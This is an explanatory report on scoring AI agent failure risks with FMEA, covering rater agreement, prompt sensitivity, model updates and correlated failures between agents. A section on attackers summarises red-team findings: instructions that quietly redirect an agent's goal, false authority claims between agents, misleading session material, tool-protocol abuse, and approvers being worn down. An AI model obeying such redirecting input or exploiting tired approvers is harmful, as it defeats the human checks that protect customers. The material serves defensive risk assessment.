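The jeweller can measure how many false refund calls its checks catch, but somebody still has to judge how bad each error would be. If two competent people give very different scores, the ranking depends on who filled in the worksheet. Much of the evidence on whether raters agree comes from hospitals, which have used FMEA since the early 1990s and have begun to apply it to text written by language models.

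In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted FMECA to discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. A panel of eight experts from several disciplines drew up a list of failure modes, with 14 in the final version, and replaced the usual 10-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability with five-point ones. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 36 summaries from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers scored the summaries independently over two rounds.

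Agreement improved between the rounds. It reached "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for severity and detectability. Users gave the framework an average of 79.2 out of 100 on a usability questionnaire.

### What the agreement statistics measure

The simplest statistic is the percentage of cases in which two reviewers give the same answer. It makes reviewers look better than they are when one answer is very common. If two reviewers each call 90% of summaries harmless but choose them at random, they will still agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

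κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two reviewers agreed on 91% of the summaries, kappa would be only 0.5. Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more reviewers. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) used it to measure agreement among three radiologists who rated the severity of wrong answers.

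*TransXplainRRG* (2026), a study of AI-written chest X-ray reports, shows how much correcting for chance agreement matters. Two radiologists put 55% of the reports in the same risk category, which gives a kappa of 0.303. When they assessed how a model had restructured reports, they agreed 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.468 because they would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance.

A weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement. It was 0.446 for the risk categories, which suggests that many of the radiologists' disagreements were small.

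For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items scored rather than differences between the reviewers. By common convention, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, one from 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial agreement, and an ICC from 0.75 to 0.90 is good.

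An ICC can describe either one reviewer's scores or the average of a whole panel, and the two can be far apart. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored about 75 "skills", add-on capabilities for medical research agents. The ICC for a single expert was 0.30, which is poor. The experts gave the same overall rank to 37% of the skills and were within one rank of each other on 75%. If eight experts were equally inconsistent, the ICC of their average score would be

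8 × 0.30 / (1 + 7 × 0.30) = 0.77

and this counts as good. A hospital that always convenes eight people could rely on such an average, but a software team with one analyst could not. The *MedSkillAudit* experts also had no reference examples to align their scores beforehand, whereas the Geneva reviewers had a first round to learn from.

### What one point does to an RPN

Weighted kappa forgives small disagreements, but the RPN can magnify them. Suppose two of the jeweller's analysts add a row for refunds that go to a cancelled card. They never differ by more than one point:

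- first analyst: 6 × 6 × 6 = 216
- second analyst: 7 × 7 × 7 = 343

The second RPN is 59% higher. Insufficient calls have an RPN of 240 in the jeweller's original worksheet, so the first analyst would deal with cancelled cards after insufficient calls and the second would deal with them before.

If the second analyst had scored 7, 6 and 5, the RPN would have been 210 and the disagreement would hardly have mattered. Disagreement changes the RPN most when one analyst is harsher on all three scores. Exact agreement is easier on a five-point scale like Geneva's, but each one-point disagreement changes the RPN by a larger proportion. Changing all three scores from 3 to 4, for example, raises the RPN from 27 to 64.

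### Two hospital teams, one process

In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) compared how two teams analyzed the same process. Both teams came from the same English hospital trust and examined how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys at high doses. Each team included at least one senior doctor, nurse and pharmacist, followed the same ground rules and agreed on its scores through discussion.

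The teams described the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists. That is a low overlap, 20% of the 83 distinct failures. Shebl reports it as 17% because the total used there counts the shared failures twice.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of RPNs | 12 to 168 | 32 to 576 |
| Total RPN of the 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
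| Failures with an RPN of 168 or more | 3 | 34 |
| Top five failures | 3 in monitoring, 2 in prescribing | 3 in administration, 2 in monitoring |

Team 2 scored the shared failures nearly four times as high as the other team did. The difference in scale alone would be harmless, but the teams also ranked the failures differently. Their top fives had no failure in common, so the hospital would have spent its money on different problems depending on which team it asked. A fixed cut-off makes this worse, since a threshold of 168 selects 3 failures from one list and 34 from the other. If each team instead acted on every RPN above its own average, they would address 26 and 24 failures, which is a similar workload, but the failures would still differ.

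The detection scores caused much of the gap. Across all the failures, Team 2's total RPN was 3.2 times Team 1's, but only 1.7 times when Shebl left detection out. On the 17 shared failures, the teams differed significantly on severity and detection but not on probability, although the sample is too small to rule out a real difference in probability.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many failures neither team thought of. Ecologists estimate an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The same calculation gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures in total. The teams found 83, so they missed about 64. The true total could be higher, because both teams were more likely to list the obvious failures, or lower, if they described some of the same failures in different words.

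Two teams are weak evidence, and they had different members. Team 1 had a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step, while Team 2 had four pharmacists and went into more detail on monitoring. Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* reports 378 potential failures at one hospital and 184 at another, but two different units should not have identical lists.

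*Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* cites a study of 19 airborne hazards in four Iranian hospitals that found much better agreement, with an ICC of 0.913. Scoring a short list of related hazards is probably easier than both finding the failures and scoring them.

### Agreement without accuracy

Two teams can agree and both be wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two antibiotic worksheets with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant reports, 13 described failures that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine concerned omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had included.

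The scores did not match the incident reports either. Most of the teams' severity scores were between 5 and 7, but the staff who reported the incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff expected most similar incidents to recur about once a year. The reports are an imperfect check, since staff do not report every incident and they record the actual harm, not the worst possible harm. Still, the hospital could resolve the disagreement about frequency by counting how often the failures occur.

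The Geneva study assessed agreement, usability and the framework's content, but not whether the highest-scoring errors harm the most patients. The summaries also came from one model and described only four patients, so the reviewers' agreement may not extend to other models or patients. Agreement could have improved because the definitions became clearer or because the reviewers learned one another's habits. Testing new reviewers who have only the written framework could show which explanation is right.

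The result is also harder to apply to tool calls. A reviewer can check a summary against the patient's record, but can't tell from the text of a refund call, or from the deletion command in Replit's case, whether anyone can undo the damage. Two reviewers could therefore agree on the error but score its severity differently because they made different assumptions about the system.

People can at least agree on whether an agent has failed. In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), two annotators separately judged 60 suspected silent failures by agents that repair security flaws, and agreed on 54 of them (kappa = 0.74). This is evidence that people can fill in the failure-mode column of a worksheet consistently, but not that they would agree on severity scores.

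### Scores from authors and from language models

Authors save time by assigning the scores themselves. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, rating 12 examples of agent failure, from leaked personal data to a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls. They say that the ratings are illustrative and that nobody has validated them.

A team should not copy these ratings into a worksheet. Five of the examples are rated "critical" and the other seven "high", so the ratings hardly separate them. Syed and colleagues also considered detectability when they rated severity, so multiplying their ratings by a detection score would count detection twice. With only one set of ratings, a reader cannot tell how much other experts would have differed, whereas a panel can at least report how much its members disagreed.

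Language models cost even less, and GPT-4o already rated severity in the τ-bench tests. *CareGuardAI* (2026) uses a small Llama model to give each answer to a patient a risk level from 1 to 5, adapted from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. If the software cannot parse the model's output, it can fall back on scoring by keywords. A score of 4 can therefore come from either method, so the log should record which one produced it.

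*CareTransition-Audit* (2026) compared 11 models with a clinician on 46 questions about each of 50 discharge summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, matching 80% of the clinician's answers, with a kappa of 0.496. On the questions about patient history and examinations, every model's kappa was close to zero. By contrast, *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a trade report, describes a leading model that agreed well with clinicians and took less than half a minute per case, compared with about ten minutes for a person.

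A model can also be useful for ranking even when its counts are unusable. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a model judge and a human annotator ranked summaries similarly by number of errors (rank correlation 0.768). But the judge reported an average of 4.3 more errors per summary than the annotator upheld, and the ICC was only 0.105. An occurrence score based on the judge's counts would be far too high. The rank correlation is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the human count includes only errors that the judge reported and the annotator upheld.

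*MedSkillAudit* suggests that an automated rater is credible for a first check if it differs from experts about as much as the experts differ from each other. This is a low standard when the experts' ICC is 0.30. A better test would compare the automated rater's scores with scores that several experts agreed on after discussing their reasons.

### The case for the discussion

FMEA's defenders reply that the scores matter less than the discussion that produces them. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and colleagues, 2010) puts the team and its meetings at the centre of the method. In such a meeting, a pharmacist may learn that nurses are waiting for a laboratory result nobody has passed on.

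Shebl's findings partly support this. Both teams' maps of the process matched what Shebl observed on the wards, and health workers interviewed around the UK found FMEA useful for identifying failures but very subjective. In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) recommended keeping the process mapping but not using the scores to set priorities.

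The reply gives a good reason to hold the meeting, but not to rank the errors, because a team that only needed the discussion could stop before multiplying the scores. The individual scores are still useful because they reveal disagreements. If one of the jeweller's analysts gives a wrong refund a severity score of 3 and another gives it a 9, perhaps only one of them knows that the bank cannot reverse the refund.

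This works only if people score separately before they talk. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, compared the average of a team's separate scores with the scores the same team agreed on by discussion, and found that the scores and priorities clearly differed. An agreed score also doesn't show whether everyone was convinced or the most senior person got their way. In *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, hospital teams in Singapore and London first did the analysis independently and then adjusted it together. One was still planning its home-dialysis programme and the other had decades of experience, so each could learn from the differences.

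Dean Franklin and colleagues estimated that a typical hospital FMEA takes 96 hours of staff time, based on eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a trial in children's and adolescents' hospital care, staff completed 8 of 19 proposed analyses in six months and dropped 7 for lack of time.

A small team could save time by discussing only the rows where the analysts' separate scores would change the order. The jeweller would record a range of 216 to 343 for cancelled cards instead of a single RPN. Insufficient calls score 240, which is inside that range, so either error could rank higher. The jeweller can measure occurrence from its logs and detection by planting errors. If both scores are 7, the range narrows to 294 to 343, and cancelled cards rank above insufficient calls whichever analyst is right about severity.

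## How prompts, tool sets and attackers change error rates

Last month's logged error rate is a good guide to next month's only if conditions stay the same. For an agent, those conditions include how customers word their requests, the tool descriptions and the model version, all of which can change without anyone editing the agent's code.

### ToolScan's four experiments

Kokane and colleagues ran four ablations, which are experiments that vary one part of the set-up and compare the results. Each one shifted particular error patterns:

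| Change | Error pattern most affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant constraints in the query | Incorrect function name | More frequent |
| Corrective feedback from the built-in check | Incorrect argument name, argument type and function name | Less frequent |
| Structured output (JSON) instead of looser text | Invalid format | More frequent |
| Similar function names in the tool set | Insufficient calls | More frequent |

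Most models invented more functions when given the irrelevant constraints, which were requirements that did not fit the available tools. Structured output lowered other scores too. Kokane and colleagues suspect that the extra brackets and punctuation leave less room for the task, but they did not test this.

The evidence on similar names is the weakest of the four. Kokane and colleagues compared environments with more and less similar function names instead of renaming the functions within one environment, and the environments also differ in other ways. For example, film queries took 11 turns on average and sports queries took 4, and a longer task gives a model more chances to leave out a call.

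In the feedback experiment, the built-in check makes errors rarer as well as detecting them, and ToolScan's error rates already reflect that reduction. A team without such a check should therefore raise both the occurrence and detection scores on its worksheet.

### Fifteen changes to an agent's inputs

In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such changes matter. For each of four models, they used 600 runs as a reference, altered one input and ran the agent again. Six of their 15 changes affected the tools' documentation, four affected the user's request and five affected the results the tools returned.

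| Error in the arguments | Change with the largest effect | Rate with that change | Rate with the other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value breaks the tool's specification | The documentation gives the wrong data type | 20.5–24% | 0–7% |
| Value does not fit the task | The user leaves out a detail | 42–59% | 1–49% |
| Invented argument name | None stands out | – | 0–4% |

Errors caused by a missing detail are also hard to notice. When the user left out the first detail, GPT-3.5 filled in a value that did not fit the task in 58% of runs. Yet 97.7% of its calls ran successfully, compared with 87.6% when the documentation gave the wrong data type. The same change in conditions can therefore make an error both more frequent and harder to detect.

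The 42–59% comes from single-turn tests, in which the model could not ask the user for the missing detail. A shop whose agent asks for a missing order number should do better.

The study also lacks a control in which the agent runs again with unchanged inputs. GPT-3.5's values failed to fit the task in 19–21% of runs even after nearly harmless changes, such as reordering the argument descriptions. Much of that could be ordinary variation between runs, so only the large differences are convincing.

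Invented argument names come closest to having a stable failure rate. Their rate stayed below 4% under all 15 changes, which is an occurrence score of 2 or 4 on the jeweller's bands. Xiong and colleagues conclude that these errors result more from the model's limitations than from its inputs. But feedback changed even this rate in ToolScan.

### The same request in other words

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents still succeed when a task is reworded. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. An agent's prompt robustness is its success rate on the reworded tasks divided by its success rate on the originals, capped at 1.

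Princeton reports scores from 0.76 to 0.96 for the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored 0.872 on the airline tasks, so its success rate fell from 60% to about 53% and its failure rate rose from 40% to about 47%. Most of the agents handled simulated timeouts and garbled tool responses better than rewording.

A model can score 1 even when wording affects its results, because the ratio stays at 1 if rewording breaks five tasks and repairs five others. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.000 on the airline tasks, but according to Princeton, Haiku had completed only 20.5% of the original tasks, so there were few successes for rewording to break.

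In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied why wording matters by giving six open models the same questions in five wordings, along with tools that could help. One question asked how many heavy atoms a molecule contains. Qwen3-8B called the right tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong.

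The share of all molecule questions on which the model called a tool varied between wordings by 43 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 27 for Phi-4 and 22 for Llama-3.1-8B. Answers that used a tool were nearly always right, so the rate of wrong answers mostly followed the rate of skipped tools. A worksheet with one occurrence score for skipped tools would hide this variation.

The most extreme case was Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, which called a tool on at most 3% of questions when the prompt asked for the answer alone and on at least 61% under the other wordings. But a request for the answer alone could reasonably mean "skip the working", so the wordings may not have been fully equivalent.

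A different description of the tools reduced the variation on molecule questions to 7 points or less, and the models' native tool-calling format eliminated it in the three models tested. But on mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's rate of tool use ranged from 24% to 84% even in the native format.

Other evidence on formats is also mixed. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a test of tasks with several functions to choose from. Models in a dedicated function-calling mode averaged about 77.5 errors in the number of calls they made, compared with 21 for models with ordinary prompts. A team that changes the output format should measure its errors again instead of assuming that a stricter format is safer.

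Some studies have found less sensitivity to wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite a simulated benchmark in which rewording queries affected agents less than most other disturbances did, and a study that attributed much of the apparent sensitivity to crude methods of reading the models' answers. The models in their own experiments had at most 72 billion parameters, so the 43-point variation is a poor estimate for a leading model. GPT-5.2's result suggests that the problem is smaller in leading models but still present.

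### What an average error rate hides

A 10% error rate can mean that the agent fails 10% of the time on every task, or that it always fails on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish these cases by outcome consistency, which is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

*p* is the agent's success rate on one task. If *p* is 0.9 on every task, outcome consistency is 0.8², or 0.64. If *p* is 0 on a tenth of the tasks and 1 on the others, outcome consistency is 1 on every task, and so is the average.

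If the errors are spread evenly, the jeweller could have the agent work out each refund three times and pay the amount that at least two attempts agree on. At most 2.8% of refunds paid this way would be wrong. If the errors are concentrated in certain requests, all three attempts would fail on them. The jeweller could instead identify those requests, perhaps orders paid partly with a gift card, and send them to a clerk.

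When errors are concentrated in certain kinds of request, the overall error rate also depends on how often customers make those requests. If the agent fails on every gift-card order but no others, and gift-card orders rise from 10% to 30% of all orders after Christmas, the error rate rises from 10% to 30% even though the agent hasn't changed.

GPT-5.5's failures on the airline tasks are fairly concentrated in certain tasks. It succeeded in 79.5% of attempts. If it had the same chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency would be about 0.35, but Princeton reports 0.829.

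Part of that gap is an artefact of small samples. With only *K* attempts per task, the expected score is too high by

4*p*(1 − *p*) / *K*

With three attempts per task, an agent with a uniform success rate of 79.5% would score about 0.57 on average instead of 0.35, which is still well below 0.829.

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so high consistency is not necessarily good. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency is 0.761, mainly because it keeps failing the same tasks. Consistency also depends on the kind of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the combined score for consistency of outcomes, steps and resource use is 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

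### When a tool description or the model changes

An agent chooses its tools mainly by their descriptions, which other companies often write. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested pairs of identical tools after adding a sentence to one tool's description that recommended that tool. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used it more than seven times as often as the other. This did no harm because the tools were identical, but if one tool refunds a single item and the other a whole order, a small edit to either description could raise the rate of wrong refunds.

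The company that provides the model can also change it. Most of the evidence on updates comes from tasks other than tool use, but it shows that their effects can be uneven. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the newer model lost 4.8% of items under one prompt and 11.5% under another. An update's effect depends on the team's own prompt, so the team cannot simply look it up. The team also can't easily predict which requests will suffer, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that worked across updates.

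A model's behaviour sometimes changes while its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment in May and June 2026 with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference, which the paper attributes to an unannounced update.

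*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a weaker case of a suspected silent change, in which a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. Ordinary variation between runs could explain this equally well. The same small study found that tasks with structured output changed more between Claude versions than database and login functions did.

### Attackers choose the rare case

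All of these rates come from requests by people who want the agent to work, or from researchers who imitate them. An attacker looks for requests that make the agent fail. Suppose one request in 10,000 has an odd feature, and the jeweller's agent pays the wrong account on 80% of such requests. Ordinary customers would cause about 0.8 wrong payments per 10,000 requests, which gives an occurrence score of 2. An attacker who discovers the feature could send 50 such requests and cause about 40 wrong payments.

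Under any given condition, the agent is equally unreliable with or without an attacker. An ordinary error rate is an average weighted by how often each condition occurs, but an attacker can make the worst condition occur every time. Testing on ordinary requests cannot correct the occurrence score for this, because the frequency now depends on what the attacker wants and has the resources to do.

Attackers can also bring failure modes that the worksheet lacks. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a list of failure modes for agents in April 2025. In June 2026, after a year of testing, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories:

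- compromised plug-ins and other outside components
- instructions that quietly redirect the agent's goal
- false claims of authority between agents
- misleading images or screen content
- misleading material introduced early in a session
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of how the agent is built

The testing confirmed some of the original predictions, refuted others and revealed failure modes that nobody had anticipated. Some of the additions reflect new technology, so more imagination in 2025 could not have predicted all of them. Agents that operate a screen, for example, had only recently moved from research into products.

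Microsoft found that human approval was the most consistently exploited weakness, partly because approvers grow tired, as the jeweller's clerk might. The detection score of 3 for the confirmation step was based on the assumption that wrong refunds reach the clerk by chance, but an attacker can choose errors that the clerk is likely to miss. Microsoft reports no rates, only descriptions such as "very high frequency". Even exact rates could not be used as an occurrence score, because a red team chooses its targets much as an attacker does.

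The jeweller should give attacks their own rows, assume somebody will try them, and judge each row by how much an attacker could take. If refunds can only go back to the card that paid for the order, an attacker cannot redirect the money to another account. A daily limit on refunds without a manager's approval would cap the remaining loss, however often the attack works.

### Can a worksheet state the operating conditions?

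A defender of FMEA could reply that mechanical failure rates are not constant either. A bearing fails sooner under a heavy load or high temperature, so engineers state the conditions for which a rate is valid. The 1980 military standard did so, and an analyst could do the same for an agent.

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a specified time under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition needs a clear meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of conditions, and that agents currently lack all three. For instance, an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, or meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Rabanser and colleagues still want researchers to work towards such definitions, as aviation and other industries have done.

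This objection is convincing for an agent that browses the whole web, but less so for one that issues refunds. The jeweller can define a wrong refund by comparing the payment with the order, and its past requests show what customers usually ask for. Some conditions, such as conversation length, resemble mechanical load because a team can measure them and set limits. Albayaydh and colleagues cite web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a long history of earlier interactions.

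The effect of wording is harder to bound than the effect of load or temperature. If engineers test a bearing at 20°C and 80°C, they can usually estimate how it will behave at 50°C. Two wordings of a request have no midpoint, and engineers can infer little about a third wording from the results for both. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used ten wordings instead of five, the range of accuracy differences between models on molecule questions grew by a median factor of 2.88. They also found that no single wording was worst for all the models. The range from a test therefore covers only the wordings tried, and other wordings could produce results outside it.

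A team can reduce this problem by letting customers pick the item from a list of their orders, so the agent doesn't have to identify it from a description.

The reply therefore holds for everything the team controls, such as the instructions, tools and permissions. It is also reasonable for ordinary customers, as long as the team keeps sampling real requests. It does not help against attackers, who have an incentive to go outside the stated conditions.

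### A range of rates for each configuration

A worksheet that accounts for this would start with the configuration, including the exact versions of the model, the instructions and the tool descriptions. It would then list several rates for each failure mode instead of one. The example below uses invented counts for wrong values at the jeweller's, before the confirmation step, with a severity score of 9 and a detection score of 8. A rate above 20% gets an occurrence score of 10.

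| Configuration | Requests tested | Wrong values | Rate (95% interval) | Occurrence | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Complete requests from last month | 12 of 400 | 3% (1.7–5.2%) | 4–6 | 288–432 |
| Current | The same requests, reworded | 20 of 400 | 5% (3.3–7.6%) | 4–6 | 288–432 |
| Current | Requests that do not name the item | 44 of 200 | 22% (17–28%) | 8–10 | 576–720 |
| New tool description | Complete requests from last month | 4 of 400 | 1% (0.4–2.5%) | 2–4 | 144–288 |

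If the RPN for insufficient calls stays at 240, wrong values rank first across their whole RPN range in the current configuration. With the new tool description, the range for wrong values includes 240, so the jeweller would need more trials to know which problem ranks first.

The team should also record how common each kind of request is. If 5% of customers don't name the item, the overall rate of wrong values is about 4%. If a redesigned contact form raises that share to 20%, the overall rate rises to 6.8% and the occurrence score goes from 4 to 6.

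These rates may no longer apply once the configuration changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that ordinary change control can miss a provider's new model because the customer's own organisation didn't make the change. It proposes suspending an affected agent after each new version until the agent passes validation again. This is sensible for an agent that pays out thousands of dollars, but probably excessive for one that searches for films.

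Suspension works only if the team knows about the update. To catch unannounced changes, the jeweller can run a fixed set of saved requests every night and compare the outcomes. *RADE* (2026) proposes comparing two versions by the share of requests for which the type of outcome differs. If 16 of 400 saved requests switch between a refund and a refusal, the statistic is 4%, and somebody should read those 16. The statistic would not count a refund that changes from $40 to $95, because both outcomes are refunds, so the jeweller must also compare the amounts.

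Some of those differences will appear even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 2023 models in which answers from the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The jeweller should therefore run the saved requests several times on the first day to see how often the outcomes normally differ. If that rate is 4%, then 16 changed outcomes are no sign of an update.

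## When errors cause or accompany other errors

A worksheet can list an accurate rate for every error without showing how often two errors happen together. Suppose a refund agent gets 5% of amounts wrong, and a second agent that checks the amounts makes a mistake on 5% of requests. Both go wrong on 0.25% of requests if their mistakes are independent, but on 5% if they always make mistakes on the same requests. The worksheet would be identical in both cases, but 20 times as many wrong refunds would go unnoticed in the second.

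Errors can occur together for several reasons. An early error can make later ones in the same run more likely. Several agents can share a weakness, often because they run on the same model. A checker can also miss the mistakes that the agent tends to make.

### Errors that lead to more errors in one run

In ToolScan, the small models that kept repeating failed calls also tended to leave out necessary ones, and Kokane and colleagues concluded that the repetition often leads to the omissions. This is plausible because ToolScan limits the number of steps, so a model that keeps repeating a call can run out of steps before it finishes the query.

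The correlation is weak evidence that looping causes omitted calls, because it compares different models and some models do badly on every error pattern. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, scored 0.20 or less on all seven. GPT-4o rarely repeated a call but still often made too few. A better test would use software to stop a single model from looping, then check whether it still omitted as many calls.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a more controlled experiment. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

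Longer tasks are less likely to be completed without a mistake, even if accuracy per turn stays constant. If a model is right with probability *p* in each turn, the chance of *t* turns without a mistake is *p* to the power of *t*, so a model with 99% accuracy has only about an even chance of completing 69 turns without one. But accuracy per turn also fell. To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The model was less accurate at turn 100 when more of the answers in its history were wrong. Very large models performed well after a long history of correct answers but still did worse after a history of errors.

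Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents reason this way, so they may be less vulnerable than these results suggest. The task was also much simpler than most agents' work.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without a failed action and in only 8.2% of runs with one. Hard tasks could explain this gap, since they cause both more failed actions and more failed runs. The team therefore paused runs, inserted failed actions and their error messages into the history, and let the agent continue from the same situation with the same number of steps left. In other runs, they inserted neutral text of the same length.

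| Turns inserted | Change in success rate, failed actions | Change in success rate, neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

Earlier failures make later ones more likely, but the effect is much smaller than the raw gap of 32 points. The errors themselves lowered performance by 2 to 4 points more than neutral text did. The rest of the gap came from the added length, which is consistent with research cited in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), where even blank space lowered performance. The experiment does not account for the steps that real failures use up.

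This matters for the jeweller's worksheet, which gives invented names and wrong types a severity score of 2 because schema validation rejects those calls. At GPT-4's rates, there would be about 19 such calls per 100 requests. If each lowered the chance of success by 4.5 points, as in ALFWorld, they would cause about 9 more failed requests per 1,000, too few to change the ranking much. However, the worksheet would list those failures under patterns such as insufficient calls, without showing that a rejected call had contributed.

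### When deleting an error makes things worse

One repair is to delete failed calls from the history, which is safe only if those calls changed nothing. When Wang and colleagues deleted one failed turn, success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the history and the facts disagree. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, they stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They then varied whether the change had really taken effect and whether the history reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over from there. Their average success rates were:

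| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change took effect | 49% | 38% |
| The change did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

A false report lowered success in both rows. For the jeweller, a false report of success could mean a customer never gets the money, and a false report of failure could lead to a second payment.

In another benchmark, the agent had already saved a wrong value. A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value raised the next model's accuracy on the remaining items from 51% to 66%. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the right value lowered it from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place.

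The jeweller's software could therefore delete rejected calls after the agent has corrected them, but it should keep every call that ran and add a note to any that were wrong. The 66% is probably the best case, because the note supplied the correct value, which in practice somebody would first have to find.

### Two agents on the same model

Teams often add a second agent, hoping it will succeed where the first one fails. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same task. The retail and finance tasks included adding up orders, applying refund policies and checking transaction limits. Ordinary code scored the results, so no language model could introduce scoring errors.

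In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another. The first always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, on a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B), or on a Google model (Gemma 3 12B). Each combination attempted 6,000 tasks.

| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
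| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When both agents used the same model, they failed together two and a half times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. At least one agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 (90%) of those.

These figures could reflect both a weakness the agents share and errors passed on when the second agent received the first one's work. The team also ran agents separately on the same tasks. Two agents on the same model still both failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. If their failures were independent, that share would be about 24% at these failure rates. A shared weakness therefore explains much of the overlap, though the handoff may have added to it.

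Agents may also fail the same tasks because those tasks are hard or their instructions are unclear. If two agents failed every task of one type and passed all the others, their failures would coincide completely, whichever models they used. This may be why failures still overlapped so much between agents from different companies. It can't be the whole explanation, because switching to a different model consistently weakened the link between the failures.

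Choosing a second model from a different company made no consistent difference. Ministral 8B is weaker than the other two models, which distorts a simple comparison of overlaps, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also compared odds ratios, which adjust for how often each agent fails. In the main experiment, they found no significant difference between a second model from the same company and one from another. With only one model in each group, this is weak evidence about companies in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

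The assumption that agents fail independently can also be wrong when failure rates are low. When Grok 4.5 replaced the first agent, it failed only 1.7% of 1,901 tasks. If the two agents had failed independently, both would have failed on about 2 tasks, but both failed on 33. Each time, the second agent had received work from the failed first agent, so much of the excess could come from the handoff.

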